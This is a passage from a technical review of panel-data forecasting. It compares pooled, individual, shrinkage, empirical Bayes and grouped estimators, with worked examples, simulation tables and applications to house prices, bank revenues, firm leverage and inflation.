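The one-regressor example with 25 periods shows why the method with the lowest average error may not be the best for the worst-served unit. Separate estimation has an excess MSFE of s² = 0.04 for every unit. The true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the combination with the lowest average error gives the individual forecast a weight of w = 0.36. For a unit whose slope differs from the average by η, the excess MSFE is η² under pooling and w²s² + (1 − w)²η² under the combination.

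| Distance of the unit's slope from the average | Individual | Pooled | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.042 |
| 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.203 | 0.088 |
| Average over all units | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

The combination has by far the lowest average error, but a separate regression would forecast better for a unit whose slope is three standard deviations from the mean. If the slopes are normally distributed, pooling beats separate estimation for 82% of units, and the combination beats it for 95%.

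A high share of units that gain is not enough to show that a method is good. The combination beats the individual forecast whenever

η² < s²(1 + w)/(1 − w).

With w = 0.9, this holds for every unit within 0.87 of the average, which is nearly six standard deviations. Almost every unit would gain, but the average excess would fall only from 0.040 to 0.033. Methods that stay close to the individual forecasts therefore look safe by this measure. It can also be misleading to count how rarely a method is the worst. Random effects estimation was never the worst method for consumer prices, yet it beat individual estimation for only half of the series. Its forecasts usually lie between those of other methods, so another method is nearly always further from the truth.

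Pick and Timmermann suggest that a forecaster who wants to avoid very poor forecasts could minimise the largest MSFE of any unit. But the largest MSFE may belong to the unit with the most noise, which no method can reduce. Using regret, the gap between each unit's error and the lowest error available for that unit, avoids this problem. Pick and Timmermann describe a method by Giacomini and colleagues that uses each unit's own history to weight its individual forecast against the pooled one, choosing the weights to keep the largest possible regret small.

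The average forecast error over all 362 areas may be the right measure for a lender with mortgages in every one, perhaps weighted by the size of its loans, but it matters little to a city government that needs only its own forecast. A trial of grouped forecasts should therefore report both the average error and its distribution across units.

### Empirical Bayes for very short panels

The formula that Pesaran and colleagues use needs a separate regression for each unit. Liu and colleagues study panels with so few periods that such regressions are very noisy, such as data on start-up companies or on banks after a change in regulation. They let some coefficients differ across units and keep the others common. In their basic model, each unit has its own intercept λ_i, and all units share the coefficient ρ on the lagged outcome. The forecast takes three steps:

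1. Estimate ρ from the whole panel with a method that remains consistent when T is small, such as the generalised method of moments.
2. Average y_it − ρ̂y_i,t−1 over time for each unit. This gives a noisy estimate λ̂_i of its intercept.
3. Estimate the density p of these intercepts across units, together with the units' starting values y_i0, and correct each intercept with Tweedie's formula.

With normal noise of variance σ², the forecast is

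ŷ_i,T+1 = ρ̂y_iT + λ̂_i + (σ̂²/T) × ∂ log p̂(λ̂_i, y_i0)/∂λ̂_i.

The last term moves each estimated intercept towards more common values, which offsets the effect of luck on the highest and lowest estimates. Including the starting value allows the intercepts of banks that began with high revenues to differ systematically from those of other banks.

Liu and colleagues forecast, one year ahead, the revenue of US bank holding companies before provisions for loan losses. Their samples covered 460 to 725 companies, depending on the period. The model gave each bank its own response to unemployment, an interest rate and an interest rate spread. The empirical Bayes forecasts were considerably more accurate than forecasts that did not use the distribution across banks. Pick and Timmermann add that the method also did better than a version based on pooled least squares.

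Liu and colleagues used the actual values of the economic variables for the forecast year, so a bank regulator could not have made these forecasts at the time. This suits stress tests, where the regulator specifies the economic conditions. When they replaced the actual values with those of a severe downturn, predicted revenues changed very little compared with the differences between banks.

The theoretical guarantee for shrinkage forecasts covers only the average squared error over all units, so a bank with an unusual intercept can still get a worse forecast than one based on its data alone.

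### Averaging models with different amounts of pooling

Wang, Zhang and Paap (2019), in *To pool or not to pool*, average estimates from models that pool the data to different degrees, rather than assigning each unit to a single estimated group. One way to choose the weights is Mallows' criterion, which adds a penalty of 2σ² per coefficient to the sum of squared residuals.

The simplest case has only two models, full pooling and separate estimation, and a known noise variance that is the same for all units. With weight w on the individual estimates, the criterion is

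RSS + (1 − w)²S + 2σ²K(wN + 1 − w),

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals from the separate regressions and S = Σ(b̂_i − b̂_pool)′X_i′X_i(b̂_i − b̂_pool). Setting its derivative to zero gives

w = 1 − σ²K(N − 1)/S.

With one equally precise coefficient per unit, this is the James–Stein weight with N − 1 in place of N − 3, so the two methods give nearly the same results in large panels. In the six-city example, S is 15.5, and the weight is 0.68 instead of the James–Stein value of 0.81. The average squared error is then 0.0142, compared with 0.0121 for the individual estimates, so averaging can increase the error when the panel has only a few units.

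Wang and colleagues found that no estimator is best in every setting. Their own estimator did best when differences between units were moderate, and it remained reliable when they were very small or very large. They applied it to sovereign credit default swap spreads, the price of insurance against a government's default. According to Pick and Timmermann, averaging with Mallows' criterion works well when the regressors explain much of the outcome. When they explain less, Swamy's older estimator, which treats the coefficients as random, did best in the simulations.

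Pesaran and colleagues point out that the analysis excludes lagged outcomes and coefficients correlated with the regressors. It also bases the weights on in-sample fit rather than expected forecast errors.

### Deciding whether to pool before the forecasts are tested

The Diebold–Mariano test needs a record of past forecasts, but two other methods compare pooled and individual estimation using only the estimation sample. In 2022, Pesaran and colleagues proposed a test of the null hypothesis that pooled and individual estimation have equal expected forecast errors. Kutta and colleagues object that, if the coefficients are random draws, this hypothesis is random too and has probability zero of holding exactly. In December 2025 they therefore proposed a confidence interval instead of a test.

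The interval is for the average MSFE of pooling minus that of separate estimation. Its centre is

D̂ = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i′(b̂_i − b̂_pool))² − 2V̂,

where V̂ is the average estimated variance of the individual forecasts due to errors in the coefficients. This is the double subtraction from the break-even calculation, applied to forecasts instead of coefficients. The 95% interval is

D̂ ± 1.96 τ̂/(T√N),

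where τ̂ measures how much the squared gaps between the two forecasts vary because of noise. If the whole interval is below zero, pooling is expected to forecast better. If it is above zero, separate estimation is.

In the one-regressor example at T = 25, D̂ would be about −0.0175. With 362 units and independent normal noise, the interval would run from about −0.026 to −0.009, which favours pooling. With 50 units it would run from −0.040 to 0.005, which includes zero, so the data would not show whether pooling is better.

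The theory rules out lagged outcomes, so it does not cover the house-price regressions. The noise can be correlated over time and across units, but the correlation must fade quickly as periods get further apart and as units get further apart in the list, so the order in which cities are listed would matter. With a few exceptions, the coefficients can differ by only about 1/√T, the range in which it is difficult to choose between the two methods. N must also grow more slowly than T².

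Kutta and colleagues tested the interval only on simulated data. It can be unreliable in short panels. With 500 units, equal slopes and unit-specific intercepts, the 95% interval contained the true difference in 36% of runs with 10 periods and 94% with 20. When the noise variance depended on a regressor and the method ignored this, coverage was 74% with 500 units and 60 periods. Modelling the variance correctly raised coverage above 95%.

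Most of these designs are also easier than the close cases the interval is meant for. When half of the units had slopes of 1 on all five regressors and the rest had slopes of 2, pooling would add about 7.5 to the MSFE at typical regressor values, while separate estimation with 20 periods would add less than 0.4. With 100 units, the interval was about 1.5 wide, so it would almost always identify the better method.

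## Grouped forecasts tested in simulations and on real data

Researchers have tested grouped forecasts much less than shrinkage forecasts. Few if any published studies compare two-step k-means on estimated coefficients, or panel clusterwise regression, with pooled, individual and empirical Bayes forecasts on the same panel. Studies tend to test either shrinkage or grouping, but not both. *Machine Learning and Shrinkage in Dynamic Panel Forecasting* (Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero, 2026), for example, compares pooled, fixed effects, ridge, lasso and empirical Bayes forecasts of firms' leverage, but no grouped ones. Most of the evidence on grouped forecasts comes from methods related to k-means, which form groups by Bayesian sampling, cross-validation or industry.

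### Bayesian grouping in short panels

Boyuan Zhang's *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* comes closest to testing k-means. In its model, the outcome depends on its own lag and on an intercept that all members of a group share. The simulated panels have 100 units and 11 periods.

The method does not fix the number of groups. It gives the possible groupings a prior distribution called a Dirichlet process. In one standard version of the sampler, each unit in turn leaves its group and draws a new one with probabilities

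P(existing group g) ∝ n_g L_i(g),  P(new group) ∝ a L_i(new).

Here n_g is the number of other units in group g, and L_i(g) is the likelihood of unit i's data under that group's coefficients. L_i(new) averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of coefficients, and the constant a controls how readily new groups form. With a = 1, the expected number of groups among 100 units is about five under the prior. When a unit's data fit two groups equally well, the unit is more likely to join the larger one. If the groups have 80 and 19 other units, it joins the larger one about 81% of the time, ignoring the chance of a new group. K-means assigns units without regard to group size.

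After each pass through the units, the sampler redraws the group coefficients. The forecast averages over M such draws:

ŷ_i,T+1 = (1/M) Σ_m z_i′θ^(m), where θ^(m) belongs to unit i's group in draw m.

A borderline unit therefore gets a forecast between those of its possible groups, as with the probability weights of a mixture model.

In the simulations, these forecasts were more accurate than those from standard panel estimators and from a two-step Bayesian estimator that took its groups from k-means. The k-means step found about 2.2 groups on average when there were four. But it clustered the data themselves, not estimated coefficients, and used the silhouette to choose the number of groups, G. The silhouette compares each unit's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It favours a few well-separated clusters, so it can merge groups that lie close together.

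Clustering outcomes is also risky when they depend on their own past. With a lag coefficient of 0.8, a firm that starts 5 units above its long-run mean averages about 1.7 units above it over the next 11 years, even without noise. K-means could group firms by where they started instead of by their intercepts. The simulation is good evidence against using k-means on outcomes, but it provides little evidence about using it on coefficients.

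The same study forecast the investment rates of 337 US firms from 15-year windows, and forecasts based on the estimated groups again improved on those from standard panel estimators. The gain combines the effects of grouping and of averaging over many groupings, and this averaging is itself a form of shrinkage.

*Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models* (Zhang, 2022) lets the forecaster add beliefs about whether pairs of units belong to the same group. A positive link means two units probably belong together, as Sweden and Finland might, and a negative link means they probably don't. Each link has its own level of confidence, and the data determine how strongly the links count overall. For example, the data alone might make a city twice as likely to belong to group 2 as to group 1. If a link to a city in group 1 multiplies the odds of group 1 by four,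 the probability of group 1 rises from 33% to 67%.

Pairwise links are easier to specify than the prior probabilities in Bonhomme and Manresa's penalty, which needs one for each combination of unit and group. With four groups, the house-price panel would need 1,448 probabilities, and any other number of groups would require a new set. The links also work with k-means. Zhang shows that the Bayesian assignment step closely resembles the one in constrained k-means, an existing algorithm that uses such links.

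In simulations, the links improved the estimates of the coefficients and of the number of groups, and the method forecast better than models with fully common or fully separate coefficients. In an application to components of the US consumer price index, prior knowledge improved density forecasts (probability distributions for next period's inflation) when the data alone were not fully informative. This is weaker evidence of a lower MSFE, because a density forecast can improve when the model captures the noise variance better, even if its central prediction stays the same. Zhang lists group-specific variances among the main reasons for the gain.

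### A separate estimation set for each unit

When units are divided into groups, city A uses data from city B only if B also uses data from A. Nibbering and Paap (2019) drop this restriction in *Panel Forecasting with Asymmetric Grouping* by choosing a separate set of units for each forecast, so the number of groups no longer matters.

Two units with equally variable regressors show why this can help. Let the average squared regressor be 1 and the slopes differ by d. A separate regression gives unit 1 an excess MSFE of σ_1²/T. Pooling the two units gives it

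d²/4 + (σ_1² + σ_2²)/(4T),

which is lower if d² < (3σ_1² − σ_2²)/T. The condition for unit 2 swaps the variances, so pooling can help one unit and hurt the other. The table uses T = 25, slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, and noise variances of 1 and 4.

| City | Own data only | Both cities' data |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (variance 1) | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| Noisy (variance 4) | 0.160 | 0.113 |

The noisy city should borrow from the quiet one, but not the reverse.

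Nibbering and Paap choose each unit's set by leave-one-out cross-validation. They omit one of the unit's periods, estimate the coefficients from the rest of the set's data, and predict the omitted outcome. A shortcut avoids repeating the regression for every period. The prediction error equals

û_it / (1 − x_it′(Σ X_l′X_l)⁻¹x_it), summed over the units l in the set,

where û_it is the ordinary residual. The set with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors wins.

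Trying every set is feasible only in small panels. With 10 units there are 512 sets to check for each forecast, but with 50 there are about 560 trillion. For large panels, the method ranks all units by how well each one's coefficients fit the target unit's past outcomes, then compares only the best unit, the best two, and so on up to the whole panel. In the house-price data this would mean 362 sets per area.

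Each simulated panel had 10 units, 20 periods and three coefficients per unit, and each design was run 1,000 times. The table gives errors relative to those from estimating each unit separately. "Explained" is the share of the outcome's variance that the regressors explain. The last column uses the true groups.

| Coefficients | Explained | Pooled | Classifier-Lasso | Separate sets | True groups |
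|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 40% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Three groups | 40% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Six groups | 40% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| All different | 40% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| All equal | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Three groups | 90% | 8.84 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Six groups | 90% | 7.79 | 1.90 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| All different | 90% | 10.84 | 1.96 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

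These ratios make the gains look larger than they would to a forecaster. Nibbering and Paap set the noise in the forecast period to zero, so the ratios compare excess MSFEs, which leave out that noise. With three coefficients and 20 periods, halving the excess lowers the total MSFE by only about 7 or 8%.

Separate sets beat individual estimation in every design. When all units are alike, however, cross-validation leaves out many units that would have helped, and the excess error is almost five times that of pooling. With three true groups, even the better of the two estimated groupings has more than twice the excess error of the true grouping.

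The comparison puts Classifier-Lasso at a disadvantage in the last two designs, because Nibbering and Paap let it choose at most five groups when those designs have six and ten distinct coefficient vectors. Its poor results there come from having too few groups as well as from the symmetry requirement.

They also forecast the leverage of 172 US firms from six lagged predictors, using yearly data from 1963 to 2003. They re-estimated the coefficients each year on all earlier data and made forecasts for 1989 to 2003. The table gives MSFEs relative to those of individual regressions, for the 10 largest firms, the 25 largest and all 172.

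| Firms | Pooled | Classifier-Lasso | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 25 | 1.019 | 1.007 | 0.880 |
| 172 | 1.204 | 1.055 | 0.925 |

Among the 10 largest firms, Classifier-Lasso found a single group, so it matched pooling exactly. In the full panel, its two-group forecasts avoided most of the error that pooling added but were still less accurate than those from separate regressions. The separate sets were much smaller, with half of the firms using data from seven firms or fewer, including themselves, for the 1989 forecasts. Fifteen years is a short test, because a market-wide shock affects every firm's forecast error in the same year.

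### Groups that change over time

Smith (2018), in *Forecasting Panel Data with Structural Breaks and Regime-specific Grouped Heterogeneity*, lets the groups change over time. Break dates shared by all units divide the sample into regimes, and each regime has its own coefficients, group memberships and number of groups.

A Bayesian sampler estimates all of these together. To change the number of groups, it proposes splitting a random group in two or merging two groups, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the fit and the prior. Similar steps move, add and remove breaks. Each forecast uses the groups in the latest regime and averages over the draws, so it also accounts for uncertainty about when the last break occurred.

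Smith forecast monthly producer price inflation in 20 US industries from lagged inflation, lagged unemployment and aggregate inflation. The data ran from January 2004 to March 2018, and the forecasts began in January 2009. The table shows for how many of the 21 series (the 20 industries and the US aggregate) the new model had a significantly lower squared error by the Diebold–Mariano test.

| Competing model | Series with a significant gain |
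|---|---|
| Separate autoregression for each series | 20 of 21 |
| Constant groups, no breaks | 17 of 21 |
| Breaks, pooled coefficients | 20 of 21 |
| Breaks, separate coefficients | 18 of 21 |

The new model was significantly worse in only four of the 84 comparisons. For 15 series, its MSFE was more than 10% lower than with constant groups. Results were similar when industrial production replaced unemployment. The separate autoregressions use neither unemployment nor aggregate inflation, so comparing the new model with them doesn't isolate the effect of grouping.

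The model estimated breaks around February 2008 and October 2009, with ten groups before the financial crisis, five during it and nine afterwards. Machinery was in its own group before and after the crisis but shared a group with other industries during it. The standard deviation of machinery's unemployment coefficient peaked at 0.8, compared with 1.9 in the model with breaks and separate coefficients.

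The crisis regime lasted only about 20 months, and short, volatile data support fewer groups even if the true groups stay the same. Finding fewer groups therefore doesn't mean that the industries became more alike. Smith presents the extra pooling as a way to limit estimation error in such periods.

The gain over constant groups is also hard to attribute to changing memberships, because the constant-group model has no breaks in its coefficients either. A fairer comparison would include a model with breaks but fixed memberships, such as Okui and Wang's. Only one of the two breaks falls in the forecast period, so the results give little evidence of how quickly the method would detect a new break.

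### Groups set by economic reasoning

Forecasters can take groups from industry labels instead of estimating memberships. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (Roshka, 2026) does this for a quarterly panel of 93 series from 2005 to 2025. The panel contains investment measures for 82 US firms, ranked against each other each quarter, and 11 macroeconomic and institutional series such as oil prices and interest rates. The four groups are diversified firms (23 series), technology and healthcare firms (25), the macroeconomic and institutional series (11), and the remaining firms (34).

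The forecast has two stages. The first is a fixed effects regression on the lagged outcome, with one slope for the whole panel. The second forecasts the first-stage residuals using a few common patterns in them. In the main model, three blocks have their own second stage, and the remaining series use one estimated from the full panel.

The main test covers forecasts for 2015 to 2024, using five years of data before each test year. It measures accuracy by the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of squared forecast errors to squared deviations from each series' mean in the test year.

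| Model | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| One slope for all series | 0.591 |
| Separate regression for each series | 0.610 |
| One slope per block | 0.611 |
| One slope, one residual model for all | 0.630 |
| One slope per block, residual models by block | 0.661 |
| One slope, residual models by block | 0.677 |

Replacing a single residual model with a separate one for each block raised R² by 0.047, which lowers the MSFE by about 13%, and forecasts improved in all ten test years. The specification closest to the latent group model, with one slope per block, lowered the MSFE by only about 5% compared with a common slope and did no better than separate regressions. Most of the 13% reduction therefore comes from modelling how series in the same block move together, rather than from giving them the same coefficients.

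The gain vanished in more homogeneous panels. R² changed by −0.003 for 146 firms' capital spending relative to revenue, and by +0.001 for 135 firms with two ratios each. But when Roshka divided capital spending by assets instead of revenue for 146 firms, R² rose by 0.018, with a gain in every test year. Roshka concludes that the method needs series that differ enough in their persistence. Mixed data usually meet this condition, but a panel of firms can too.

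The problem with this explanation is that the blocks in both 146-firm tests were the two halves of an alphabetical list, which are unlikely to match any true groups. The gain of 0.018 must therefore have another source. Perhaps a model fitted to half as many firms overfits less. The null result for capital spending relative to revenue also doesn't test for sector groups, because the blocks did not follow sectors.

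### Conditions behind the gains and failures

In the earlier calculations, short panels offered the largest gain from known groups but the least information for finding them. The forecasting results fit this pattern. Roshka's blocks raised R² by 0.047 with five years of training data and by 0.097 with two. The shorter sample did not make the memberships less reliable, because they were not estimated from the data within each window. In the simulations with Bayesian groups, k-means had to find its groups from 11 periods, and it missed almost half of them.

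Separation between the groups matters too. Roshka also studied 109 British and European series, where the pooled slope on the lagged outcome was 0.47. Block-specific slopes, without a residual model, raised R² by about 0.10 over the global two-stage model for two blocks with slopes far from the pooled one, the macroeconomic series (0.91) and healthcare firms (0.18). They lowered R² by 0.09 for consumer firms, whose slope of 0.40 was closer to the pooled slope. Distance from the pooled slope doesn't fully explain the results, since R² rose by 0.05 for industrial firms, whose slope was 0.44.

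Estimated memberships can also be unstable. In the leverage data, Classifier-Lasso divided the 172 firms into groups of 34 and 138 for the 1989 forecasts, and of 64 and 108 for 2003, so at least 30 firms changed groups. Some may have changed their behaviour, but noisy estimates would produce the same result. In either case, a firm's past group is a weak predictor of its future coefficients.

A forecaster can also get a misleading gain by choosing the groups, or any other setting, after seeing the test results. Roshka originally picked three blocks from ten candidates using preliminary results. To check whether this inflated the gain, Roshka repeated the choice using only forecasts for 2010 to 2014, then applied the selected blocks to 2015 to 2024. The gain was 0.050, so the main result holds. The European result is less secure. Roshka chose a three-year training window after comparing several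 lengths on the same test years, and it gave a gain of 0.017. The five-year window from the US study gave a gain of 0.008 (one-sided p-value of 0.06).

Validation data can also determine the groups. Ma, López Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, group series by how well models forecast them out of sample, rather than by how similar the series look. They warn that careless specialisation can make forecasts worse than those of a single global model. Their approach rightly targets forecast accuracy but, like choosing G by forecast error, it needs a separate test period afterwards.

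### Real groups or general shrinkage

These gains do not prove that the groups are real. Pooling some units reduces estimation error even if their coefficients differ, as does any other shrinkage. Nibbering and Paap make the connection to shrinkage explicit by expressing the coefficients from a set of units as a weighted average of the target unit's own estimate and the others' estimates. In their simulations, when the regressors explained 40% of the variance and every unit had different coefficients, separate sets halved the excess MSFE although there were no groups to find.

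In the example of the quiet and noisy cities, partial weights do better than either choice in the table. The noisy city does best with a weight of 0.64 on its own estimate, and the quiet city with a weight of 0.91. The excess MSFEs are then 0.103 and 0.036, compared with 0.113 and 0.040 for the best sets. Calculating these weights requires knowing the gap between the slopes, but the lower errors show that the comparison should include a shrinkage method.

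Linear shrinkage with the right weight also beats both pooled and individual forecasts, so beating them is not enough, especially for methods that average over groupings. Beating both is more informative for ordinary k-means, which cannot do so in a large panel if the slopes are normally distributed and equally well estimated.

Another common check compares the groups with random ones of the same sizes. Roshka drew 1,000 random partitions of the 93 series. They lowered R² by 0.004 on average, and the best raised it by 0.023, well below the 0.047 from the real blocks. Shuffling only the firms and keeping the macroeconomic series together raised R² by at most 0.031. This is good evidence that sectors contain useful information about how firms' investment moves together.

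Comparing groups with random partitions is a weaker test when k-means has estimated the groups. The table compares two very large panels with 100 periods, a noise variance of 1 and a slope variance of 0.0625. In one, half of the units have a slope of 0.2 and half have 0.7. In the other, the slopes are normally distributed, with no groups. The figures are excess MSFEs, calculated from the earlier formulas.

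| Method | Two real groups | Normal slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Pooled | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Two random groups | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Two k-means groups | 0.0016 | 0.0291 |
| Linear shrinkage | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |

K-means easily beats random groups in both panels, because it puts units with similar slopes together whether or not they form distinct types. Only the comparison with linear shrinkage helps tell whether distinct types exist. Even then, k-means could beat linear shrinkage because the coefficients are skewed or heavy-tailed, so a better forecast doesn't prove that there are exact groups. A nonparametric empirical Bayes forecast is a useful second comparison, because it adapts to the shape of the coefficient distribution without assigning units to groups.

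A more direct comparison uses two forecasts that shrink each unit's estimate by the same fraction, one towards the overall mean and the other towards the mean of the unit's group. If the second is more accurate in later data, the groups add information that general shrinkage does not. Repeating the comparison with randomly assigned groups would show how much of the difference could arise by chance.

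The average error can also hide which units each method forecasts well. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) gives the example of comparing pooled with unit-by-unit forecasts, where pooling is biased for units whose slopes differ from the pooled slope. It proposes clustering units by the difference between the two methods' forecast losses, then testing whether the methods are equally accurate within each cluster. A forecaster could use this test to see whether grouping beats shrinkage for an identifiable part of the panel.

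The house-price panel would suit these comparisons. Empirical Bayes lowered the MSFE there by almost 10%, and a grouped forecast would have to beat it, as well as pooling, to show a benefit beyond general shrinkage.
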